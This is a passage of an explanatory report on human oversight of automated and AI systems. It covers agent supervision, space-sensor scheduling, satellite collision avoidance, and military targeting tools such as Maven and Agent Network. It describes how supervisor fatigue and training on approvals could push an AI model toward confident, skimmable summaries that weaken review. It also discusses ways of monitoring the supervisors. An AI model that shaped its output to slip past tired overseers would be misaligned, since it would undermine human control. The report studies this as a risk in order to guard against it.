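Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and a tired supervisor tends to approve anything that reads well. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will favour confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would weaken the next supervisor's review further.

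The evidence for these steps varies a lot in strength. The claim about lost awareness has the best support, since experiments such as Endsley and Kiris's tested it directly. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for approval fatigue among people who use agents comes largely from users' own accounts and AI companies' documents. They also cite research on hospital software, where repeated alerts can have a similar effect. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews support the claim that supervisors take shortcuts, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so the agreement between them isn't independent.

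The evidence of skill loss is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of several kinds of automation, including early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity. But those people were writing with AI rather than supervising it, and a brain measurement doesn't show whether someone would miss an agent's mistake. None of these sources shows that the feedback loop occurs, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". A proper test of the whole argument would follow supervisors for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

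It also matters whether the harm comes from supervising or from no longer doing the work. An officer who stops plotting ships' tracks will get worse at plotting them, whether or not they supervise the agent that took over. If no longer doing the work is the main cause, regular practice would help more than reducing supervision. Mitchell and colleagues treat the two together because the user of an agent is usually also its supervisor.

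People may adapt to supervising agents, as they did to search engines. One argument against this is that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions in several steps and the person has to keep up. Another is that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. These are reasons adapting could be harder, but the evidence so far covers too short a period to show that people won't manage it.

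Their proposed changes cover both software and working practices. On the watch, they might look like this:

- An officer writes down where the tanker probably is before seeing the agent's answer, or states what evidence would change the decision.
- The agent acts without approval inside set limits. Software checks routine facts, and related orders reach the officer as a batch.
- The watch looks for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It also plants known errors to see whether officers catch them.
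- Officers regularly track ships without the agent, and learn to notice when their own attention is slipping.
- Long sessions include compulsory breaks, and officers rotate between tasks.
- The person who approves an action has the right expertise and gains nothing from approving it.

The new ideas include tracking whether supervisors still ask for more information as the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires. Mitchell and colleagues ask other researchers to evaluate such measures and acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance. Supervisors may also learn to satisfy these measures without paying more attention.

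Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether a supervisor catches mistakes, but a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. An officer who finds 16 out of 20 has a measured success rate of 80 percent, while the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the officer has got worse since last month.

### What improves judgement

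Unaided people are a poor standard in some tasks. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds did little better than guessing, even with no time limit. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka's research group says the aviation industry automated flight systems partly because people had attributed so many accidents to human error. Human supervisors can also catch a system's mistakes, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he disbelieved a false missile warning.

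*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people can also do better with an agent. It tested them on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent, and they sometimes avoided a trick without noticing it. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which were shown side by side. They became less aware of the tricks, found the work more mentally demanding and felt less in control. Since results improved despite this, a watch couldn't conclude from good results alone that its officers were ready to take over.

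Training may help, but the evidence is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more background in AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice. However, they didn't test training itself, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. People who scored well in practice on the underlying task also changed their answers less often after getting advice, but this doesn't show that practice made them rely on it less.

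The case for having people judge first is somewhat stronger. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. They group it with other controlled studies that mostly use artificial tasks. Making people think first may also be unpopular, since Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

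People who form their own judgement first can still be swayed by bad advice. Every participant in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered before hearing from the adviser, and they still seem to have given way in almost half of the disagreements. Forming a judgement first also takes time. An officer who needs five minutes to study the evidence and write down an independent view can do this for 12 of the agent's 2,000 decisions in an hour. That is enough to cover the decision to send a patrol aircraft, but the officer would base it on information the agent had already chosen.

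## How is authority divided between operators and machines in space?

Space operators already let software choose much of what they observe, and researchers have asked some of them which decisions they want to keep. The U.S. Space Force tracks objects in orbit, including other countries' satellites, and has developed a system called MACHINA to run some of the telescopes it uses. Keeping track of a satellite requires regular observations, because errors in its estimated orbit grow and the satellite may change course. A telescope that watches high orbits sees a small patch of sky at a time and needs darkness and clear weather. As on the maritime watch, observing one object leaves less time for others.

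### From an objective to a schedule

Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, describe how MACHINA turns an operator's goal into telescope time. The goal might be to keep custody of one high-orbit satellite for a week.

1. The operator enters an objective, which is a mission-level task such as keeping custody of an object or searching for a new one. It has a start time, an end time and a priority.
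2. Software agents break the objective into intents. Each intent names a target and the constraints on observing it, which might include how often to look.
3. Each intent produces collection requests, which pair a target with a particular telescope.
4. A scheduler fits the requests into a timetable and the telescopes carry them out.

When the images come back, MACHINA updates its estimate of the orbit and plans again. Operators can also enter a lower-level intent themselves. The design lets another machine submit an objective or an intent, so a person doesn't have to start the process.

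The scheduler ranks possible timetables with a reward function, a formula that gives points for observations. Engineers can configure the formula, and their settings determine how many points each priority level earns. Suppose a telescope has 15 minutes free, enough for one long look at a top-priority object or three short looks at second-priority objects. If the formula gives 10 points for the top-priority object and five for each of the others, the scheduler picks the three short looks, 15 points to 10. If the top-priority object earns 20 points, the scheduler picks that one. The operator set the same priorities in both cases, so whoever chose the points made part of the decision.

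Fitzgerald and colleagues note that no single measure captures how good a schedule is. Finding the best schedule for a whole network is also NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. An operator reviewing a schedule therefore has no ideal version to compare it with, and can mainly check whether it fits what they know about the mission.

### What the operators wanted to keep

Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed people from three groups about working with MACHINA. Three were developers who test new features on real telescopes, four came from a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron that watches for threats to important satellites, and one operated telescopes in GEODSS, a worldwide network that observes high orbits. These counts add up to eight, but the paper's table of participants lists seven. The paper also describes three individual interviews and one group session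 of four, which makes seven. The participants' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

The researchers drew 22 requirements from these conversations and published seven as examples. The firmest was that people should set priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one interviewee said. The interviewees' reason was that people may have information the software lacks, such as a political development or a change in what the commander wants.

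One operator wanted to go further and approve each schedule before MACHINA carried it out, so they could adjust it using outside information. This would put a human in the loop, whereas setting priorities is part of writing the mandate. The two arrangements overlap, because an operator who hears of a diplomatic crisis and can raise a satellite's priority at once lets MACHINA plan around the new priorities, and approval then adds less protection. Approval is more useful when the operator wouldn't have thought to change the priority until they saw a strange-looking schedule.

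Most of the other published requirements were about seeing what the software was doing:

- Operators wanted to know which objectives lay behind a schedule, and to play it forward before it ran.
- They wanted the history of an object's manoeuvres and of their own observations of it. One said the current system would be fooled if two objects swapped places while nobody was looking.
- They wanted to see what other sites were scheduling, since they had little information about this.

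The four members of the detachment also sketched a display on a whiteboard, with a timeline that showed successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Operators could choose which misses should trigger an alert. Missed observations are routine and most can wait for the next scheduled observation, so an alert for every miss would make it harder to notice the few that call for immediate retasking.

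The study drew on seven or eight people, four of whom answered as a group, so it can't show how common any of these views is among Space Force operators. Several hadn't yet used MACHINA in their own work, so they described what they expected to need. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that meeting the requirements would increase trust, but they didn't measure trust or test whether operators with these features made better decisions. One of Fitzgerald's co-authors, Justin Fletcher, also co-wrote a technical account of MACHINA, so the study isn't independent of the system's developers.

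### Minutes to react

MACHINA was still in beta testing when the interviews took place. *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability*, a 2025 conference paper by Harris, Cabello, Fletcher and colleagues, calls it operational but gives no figures for its daily use. The paper reports how MACHINA performed in ten simulated launches of an anti-satellite weapon. In each, an unknown object appeared in low orbit and climbed for roughly ten hours towards the geosynchronous belt, where many communications satellites sit. The team gave MACHINA a few imprecise sightings and left it to direct simulated telescopes.

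The software found no match for the sightings in the catalogue and started scheduling observations. The first observation came after 8.4 minutes on average, and about 62 followed in each run, or one every ten minutes. A person could approve orders at that rate for a single object, but not for a whole catalogue.

Those observations produced no usable measurements while the object was in low orbit. The object moved so fast that the software couldn't match the stars in the images to a star map, which it must do to locate the object. The exposure time might have to be accurate to hundredths of a second. MACHINA had pointed the telescopes at roughly the right place, so an operator watching only the schedule would have thought the system was working well.

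Harris and colleagues also measured how long the first estimate of the orbit stayed accurate enough to point a telescope. It lasted between 10 minutes and 10.5 hours for the telescope that made the original sighting, but in nine of the ten runs it was too inaccurate from the start for telescopes elsewhere. They concluded that the same telescope should look again within ten minutes.

This leaves little time for approval. If the first observation in the tightest run came after the average 8.4 minutes, an operator would have had less than two minutes to review it before the estimate expired. The operator who wanted to approve schedules might reasonably accept an exception for launches if people had decided beforehand what counts as one.

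The Space Force has reported more about another system, ATLAS, which its operators use to maintain the catalogue of space objects and to plan and task sensors. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that the system entered operations in late September 2025 and generated more than 22.4 million sets of orbital data in about six months. That is over 100,000 a day, far too many for people to check one by one. But the count doesn't show how much of the sensor tasking ATLAS does without a person.

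### Supervising 1,000 targets in aggregate

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants satellites to do for targets on Earth what MACHINA's telescopes do for objects in orbit. Its Oversight programme is developing software to keep track of up to 1,000 targets. DARPA says on its programme page, *Oversight*, that relying on individual ground-station operators adds delay and doesn't scale to so many targets. It wants the software to do the tracking while an operator oversees it "at an aggregate level".

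The programme has moved more slowly than planned. DARPA's *Oversight Program Aims to Make Space Domain More Tactically Relevant* (2023) named Apogee Research, BAE Systems, and Systems & Technology Research as the three Phase 1 companies. They had 15 months, with a possible three-month extension, to define the tracking requirements and develop the software. The software would then run on hardware in a year-long Phase 2, and DARPA hoped to move it onto satellites in orbit by fiscal year 2026.

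BAE Systems announced its $16 million Phase 2 contract on 10 December 2025, according to SatNews' *BAE Systems Secures $16 Million DARPA Contract to Advance Autonomous Space-Based Surveillance* (2025). The 2023 timetable had implied a start about 15 months earlier, even with the extension. A year of work from December 2025 would run past the end of fiscal 2026 on 30 September 2026. As of early October 2026, there were no public reports of Oversight software managing satellites in orbit.

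In Phase 1, BAE's software performed a custody mission in a simulation with representative satellites and sensors. Phase 2 involves larger constellations and harder scenarios. According to ADS's *BAE Systems to advance autonomous space-based surveillance tech for DARPA* (2025), BAE will also install the technology on satellites and at ground stations. The successful simulation is a reason to continue, but it is little evidence of how the software would cope with real crews who hide or send false signals.

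In a 2023 report by the space journalist Sandra Erwin, a BAE director gave an example of how the system might divide authority. A satellite picks up an unexpected signal from a vessel in a controlled stretch of ocean, and its software alerts the other satellites and makes the vessel a priority. A second satellite photographs the vessel and identifies it as a fishing boat, and the network sends its position to a nearby coastguard ship. According to SpaceNews' *BAE Systems wins $16 million DARPA award to advance autonomous satellite tasking*, DARPA envisages the system doing this without waiting for human planners.

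In this example, the software changes a priority, which MACHINA's interviewees didn't want their system to do. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people could have written the rule that any unexpected signal in that area moves a vessel up the list. The software would then only be applying their priority. But moving one vessel up the list moves others down, and BAE's example doesn't cover which ship loses its next image or whether anyone finds out. A rule about suspicious signals wouldn't settle that.

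Supervising in aggregate could hide such a loss. If an operator's screen shows that the system has custody of 97 percent of 1,000 targets, the missing 30 might be scattered fishing boats or 30 of the 50 sanctioned tankers that mattered most. An operator can use a total like this to supervise the system only if someone has first decided which targets must be reported separately. DARPA's short public description doesn't explain what its operators would see.

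The Space Force hasn't settled how many objects one person can oversee. In GovExec's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Seth Whitworth, a senior official, asked what level of trust would let one member of the service review "10, 20, 1,000" objects, and said he didn't know the number. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops* quotes an official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, as saying that automation had cut the crew for a whole constellation from 17 people to three. These figures don't show whether three people notice as much as 17 did.

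GovExec also quotes Pat Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who thinks that as automated systems improve, distracted people watching them could make things less safe. His "worst nightmare" is a junior person alone on Christmas Eve, with too much data and the authority to shut down a huge system. Research on supervision supports his worry about attention. But his example is also an argument for better staffing, or for requiring two people to agree to a shutdown.

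### Spacecraft that look for themselves

Even a fully staffed ground team can't guide every observation, because a satellite in low orbit spends much of its time out of contact with its ground stations. By the time an image reaches the ground, the satellite may be on the other side of the planet.

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, which launched in 2000 and retired in 2017, was an early example of dividing this authority. For more than a decade, its Autonomous Sciencecraft software examined images on board for signs of events such as volcanic eruptions, floods and changes in ice. If the software found something, a planning program could replace a less important observation later in the schedule with another look at the same place. Scientists on the ground chose what the software should search for and how much each kind of event mattered.

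The planner could choose to observe a volcano over a glacier, but it couldn't change the satellite's operating limits. The engineers gave it a model of those limits, such as how long an instrument could run, and had the program that carried out the plan check them again. The satellite's original fault protection remained in place as a further safeguard.

Earth Observing-1 usually recognised an event after passing over it, so the second look had to wait for a later orbit. Dynamic Targeting, a method from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has the satellite look at the ground ahead before passing over it. NASA announced in July 2025 that it had tested this on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite with a processor for running AI.

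CogniSAT-6 has no separate camera for looking ahead, so the whole satellite tilted forward by 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres further along its path. Onboard software used the image to work out where clouds would not block the view. The satellite then tilted back and photographed a clear area as it passed overhead, or skipped the picture if cloud was in the way. NASA said the whole sequence took under 90 seconds and involved no humans.

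At about 7.5 kilometres a second, the satellite covers 500 kilometres in 67 seconds, and in that time it has to process the image, choose a target and turn. A person on the ground would need a continuous link and would have to answer almost immediately. Even then, the person would be telling cloud from land, which software does well.

A wrong decision in this test would have meant one photograph of cloud, or one missed clear view that the satellite could try for again another day. Cloud also hides the ground from optical satellites so often that skipping cloudy scenes saves a lot of storage and transmission time. NASA's announcement describes a demonstration by the method's own developers, and one test can't establish how often the software chooses correctly. But scientists can check its choices afterwards against the images, and nobody is trying to deceive it.

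NASA planned to follow this test with versions that search for storms and for heat from fires and volcanoes. These versions are harder to judge because a rare event is worth more than an ordinary clear view, and if the system misses one, such as the first hour of an eruption, there may be no later chance to observe it.

### The threshold for dodging

A mistake in automatic collision avoidance can destroy a satellite and leave debris that endangers other spacecraft for years. Operators still delegate the manoeuvre because they can reduce much of the decision to a number.

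Tracking organisations predict when two objects will pass close to each other and estimate the probability that they will collide. A simplified formula shows how this works. Let *R* be the combined radius of the two objects, *d* the distance by which they are expected to miss, and σ the uncertainty in that prediction. If the uncertainty is the same in both directions across the path and much larger than the objects, then

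probability ≈ (*R*² / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

For example, two satellites might have a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 300 metres. The operator tells the software to move a satellite if the probability of collision is above a threshold.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Collision probability | Move at 1 in 10,000? | Move at 1 in 1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1 in 3 billion | No | No |
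| 200 metres | 1 in 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 kilometres | 1 in 180,000 | No | Yes |

When tracking is very good, a predicted 300-metre miss is almost certain to be a miss, so the calculated probability of collision is low. The probability is also low when tracking is very poor, because the satellites could be anywhere in a large volume of space. A low probability therefore doesn't always mean that the satellites are safe. A stricter threshold makes the software move a satellite in some of these uncertain cases too, but the extra manoeuvres use fuel and interrupt the satellite's work.

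The satellite's operator usually chooses the collision risk at which the satellite moves, and many have used 1 in 10,000. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites, said in 2022 that its satellites moved at 1 in 100,000, and it later lowered the threshold to 1 in a million. A large fleet has good reason to be stricter because it has more encounters. An operator that ignores ten encounters a year, each with a risk just under 1 in 10,000, accepts about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision that year, while one that ignores 100,000 such encounters could expect about ten collisions.

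Starlink satellites receive predictions of close approaches, then plan and carry out their own manoeuvres. In filings with the U.S. Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX reported about 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024 and about 144,000, or one every 109 seconds, in the six months to May 2025. The counts depend partly on the size of the fleet, the quality of the tracking and the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre, so they don't measure danger directly. At a threshold of 1 in a million, almost all the manoeuvres respond to approaches that wouldn't have ended in a collision.

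People still decide how much risk to accept, what data to trust and which satellites should give way, and the software applies those decisions to each encounter. If the risk threshold is wrong, the software will apply it thousands of times, so the threshold deserves far more scrutiny than any single manoeuvre.

### The Aeolus encounter

Operators can use a threshold to decide when to act, but not to decide which of two satellites should move. On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) fired the thrusters of Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds, to avoid a Starlink satellite.

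The two teams had exchanged emails on 28 August. SpaceX later said that the estimated collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000, below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, and that both sides had judged a manoeuvre unnecessary. Updated tracking from the U.S. Air Force then raised the estimate to more than 1 in 1,000. ESA decided to move Aeolus and did so about half an orbit before closest approach.

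The people responsible at ESA knew about the higher risk, but SpaceX's operator never saw the later messages about it. SpaceX blamed a fault in its on-call paging system and said it would otherwise have worked with ESA to decide which satellite should move. Both satellites were unharmed.

More automation on each satellite wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. If both had detected the danger and climbed by the same amount, they could have ended up on a collision course again, even though each manoeuvre would have been sensible if the other satellite had stayed put. Automated systems need either a way to exchange plans or a rule agreed beforehand about which satellite moves.

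NASA and SpaceX adopted such a rule in 2021, agreeing that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, which would normally hold their course. The rule doesn't depend on communication during an encounter, which was the weak point in the Aeolus case. But operators have to agree to it beforehand, and they can't assume that a rival armed force will have done so.

### Where physics stops helping

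Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that AI may find a safe action but must never decide what counts as safe. A learned model's confidence isn't enough, they say, because the model can be confident but wrong in new conditions. In their company's software, learned models propose actions, a separate set of rules blocks any that break a hard limit, and a validated physics model makes the final check.

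Collision avoidance suits this design well because satellites follow known laws of motion, and a separate program can recalculate where a manoeuvre will take them before the thrusters fire. The calculation can give a collision probability of 1 in 50,000, but people have to decide whether that is too high. Delegation is easier here mainly because the operators of both satellites want to avoid a collision and can express their remaining disagreement as a number.

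No calculation can determine whether people deserve to be watched. A program can estimate where a ship will be in an hour, but two officers with the same data may disagree about whether its crew should be under surveillance. Errors are also harder to discover. If a cloud detector makes a mistake, the next image shows it. If software wrongly marks a fishing boat as suspicious, it may order more images of the boat, find something odd in one of them and treat this as confirmation.

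Surveillance can also harm the people being watched in ways that don't affect the operator. When CogniSAT-6 photographs a cloud by mistake, its operators lose a picture. When Oversight's software sends a coastguard ship to a fishing boat, the crew may lose a day's work, and they had no say in the threshold that triggered the visit. Both systems follow nearly the same technical steps: they take an image, classify what is in it and point a camera again. Experience with clouds and volcanoes is good evidence that satellites can do this reliably, but it doesn't help much in deciding which people they should follow.

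A tracking network can detect that another country's satellite has changed course, but the change might be a routine adjustment, an inspection or the start of an attack. A defensive manoeuvre in response may also look threatening to the other country. Kelly Hammett, who headed the Space Force's Rapid Capabilities Office, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that some threats would come too fast for people to be in the loop and that satellites would have to respond by themselves.

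His office's own control software, R2C2, leaves more to people in planned operations. Operators can simulate several sequences of manoeuvres, choose one and press a button, and the satellite carries it out without further instructions. Operators can compare another country's likely reactions if they have an hour to plan, but they may have only seconds if their satellite is under attack.

A fast response may save the satellite, but only if the software has interpreted the situation correctly, and there are few real attacks to test it against. Dodging an approaching object is easier to justify in advance than jamming it, because dodging is useful whether the approach is hostile or accidental. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Space Force define the boundaries of autonomy in orbit and test its systems in ways that others can audit. For a satellite defending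 itself, those boundaries would have to cover what it may do to another country's spacecraft based on a guess about intent.

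## What do commanders decide when agents scan intelligence and propose options?

Military intelligence staffs also routinely guess an opponent's intent, and the Pentagon wants AI agents to speed up that work. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The Department says the software doesn't select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

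The Department can easily keep that promise if a "decision" means only the final yes or no. How the software works determines whether commanders also control which evidence and options they see, and the Department has described the software only in outline.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The companies Palantir and Lumbra supply much of the technology. Before the launch, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described the aim as putting agents inside existing command systems. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles. The CDAO gives the full scope as "from campaign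 planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The Department said it would test the agents rigorously during development and fielding, but no public results had appeared by autumn 2026. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), a later round-up, repeats the launch claims and adds that senior officials review projects of this kind every month. The Department hasn't said publicly which databases the agents read, what a commander sees on the screen or how often an option turns out to be wrong.

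Agent Network is also only one source of agents in the Pentagon. Potomac Officers Club reports that military and civilian staff used a Google tool to create over 100,000 agents in five weeks. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that governing every agent would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Some parts of the military are more cautious. Army Cyber Command still had a human in the loop for all its agents' work in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

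### The Maven Smart System

Agent Network builds on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military already uses to plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a detailed public account of it. Project Maven began in 2017, when the Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch. The system now puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

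In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a strike goes through these steps:

1. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and draws a yellow box around each.
2. Analysts check the software's labels.
3. An operator selects a target. The software proposes aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and ranks them using such things as distance, fuel and time to strike.
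4. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

Language models now let users question the data in ordinary words. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this in Maven so far. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Palantir says its software can work with other models. A different model might summarise the same reports differently, and a commander approving options could easily miss the difference if the screen looked the same.

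*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The main reason was the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of one every four minutes. All of those strikes came before Agent Network launched.

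Claims about the time saved are harder to interpret. Stanley (2026), who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different steps, but he didn't say which steps each one covers.

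Software can save staff a lot of time without reducing the time they spend on analysis. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time putting data together and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, a ten-hour job contains 18 minutes of analysis. Software that removed only the data gathering would make the job 33 times faster. If the analysis were also cut to one minute, the job would be 600 times faster. Officials could report either figure as progress, so a claim about speed needs to include how much time people spent on judgement.

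The accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no new accuracy rate. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

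### How software narrows the options

Suppose the maritime watch's agent reads 2,000 reports overnight and in the morning offers the admiral three options for the silent tanker: send a patrol aircraft, send a warship, or ask a neighbouring coastguard to board it. By then the software has settled several questions.

- **Sources consulted:** The port authority's log records that the tanker has engine trouble, but nobody connected the log to the agent.
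- **Reports discarded:** A fisherman radioed that the crew were repairing something on deck. The agent gives unverified reports a low score and dropped this one.
- **Confidence shown:** The screen says 90 percent. That is the probability that the ship is the missing tanker, but the admiral could read it as the probability that the tanker is threatening the seabed cable.
- **Alternatives omitted:** The software ranks options by how quickly they would stop the ship. Radioing the captain to ask what is wrong came fourth, and the screen shows three.

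The admiral can reject all three options, which is a real safeguard against a harmful one. But rejecting the options doesn't reveal the omitted engine trouble or fisherman's report, and nothing on the screen gives the admiral a reason to ask about them.

Let *r* be the probability that the best available action gets through the narrowing and onto the screen, and *c* the probability that the commander picks it if it is there. The commander then chooses the best action with probability

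*r* × *c*

If the best action survives each of the four steps 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, *r* is 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. A commander who never misjudged an option would still miss the best one about one time in five. Training and rest can raise *c* but not *r*. A commander who asks for more options, or thinks of one unaided, can do better than the formula predicts, though this takes some of the time the software was supposed to save.

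Human staffs have always filtered what commanders see, and they have blind spots. Software improves on them in some ways because it can read far more and keep a record of everything it discarded. But an admiral can ask a staff officer what they almost included, and the officer may remember something that seemed odd. And if several commands use the same agent, they can all miss the same thing, which is less likely with separate staffs.

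### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays what more than two dozen current and former US officials told Bloomberg about the strike.

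The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval unit. In 2019, US analysts noticed that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system with no link to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. That entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven then recommended the school as a target for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that staff had reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

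This case resembles the port log in the maritime example, but the consequences were far worse. Someone in the US military knew that the site had changed, but the information commanders used to choose targets didn't include the warning. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. It also cites the head of Central Command, who said that humans kept the final say over what to attack. Even if they did, that authority gave little protection against an error they couldn't see.

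The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, although comparing old and new satellite images could have alerted them. This fits Bloomberg's account. People left a wrong entry in a database, and a faster process gave them less time to find it.

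Officials also told Bloomberg that some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in that data, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Automation bias may have made users who relied on Maven for this check less likely to check the intelligence themselves.

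Other safeguards had also weakened. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site, though the rules didn't require it. The Decoder reports that a separate check on the accuracy of target intelligence was also optional, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. Much of what is known about Minab comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed.

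### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools for battle planning in three events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developers built or adapted software alongside military operators in Las Vegas. In the third event, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The teams' tools generated courses of action, which are sequences of steps towards a commander's goal. For example, a course of action might set out how a bomber approaches its target and what refuelling and other support it needs.

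The results below combine *Air Force advances AI tools* (Dayton Daily News), *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* (Shephard Media), and *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a military press release (Department of War and DVIDS).

| Event | Speed | Amount or quality |
|---|---|---|
| First | Average decision time fell to about a seventh | No figure reported |
| Second | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy |
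| Third | Under one minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% for people |

The third event's figures are the most striking, but they compare the best of the tools with typical human performance. Luck helps decide which tool scores highest, so the top score can make the winner look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the top score would average about 93 percent. Luck of this kind couldn't produce a gap as large as the one between 97 and 48 percent.

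The figures also come with no explanation of who judged the plans or what made a plan viable. If the judges knew which plans came from software, or rewarded the kind of detail that software adds easily, the results could be biased towards the tools. Independent scoring is also desirable because the Air Force ran the experiment and wants to use such software. The two speed figures in the press release don't match well. It describes the tools as up to 90 percent faster, but a drop from 19 minutes to under one would be about 95 percent.

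A plan can be viable and still target the wrong building. The tools in the third event took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes, and a strike on the school in Minab could have passed all of those tests.

The second event shows more clearly how options get narrowed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, an officer would need two and a half hours to read the solutions to one problem, which nobody would do in a battle. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools ranked their solutions by the situation and the commander's intent. In practice, an officer would read the top few and rely on the ranking to rule out the other 295 or so.

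The Department of War said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Among 300 proposed solutions, that would reduce the number of invalid ones from 90 to fewer than 30. An officer who approved plans one at a time might notice that some were poor, but would be unlikely to trace them to one setting.

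Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, told the *Dayton Daily News* that the tools are "not perfect". She expects people and machines working together to outperform either alone. The comparison of 97 with 48 percent doesn't test this, since it compares a tool's output with people's. A direct test would give some officers the tool and others none, plant mistakes in the intelligence, and see which group chose better plans. The Air Force has continued the work, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a later experiment too.

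### Twenty seconds per target

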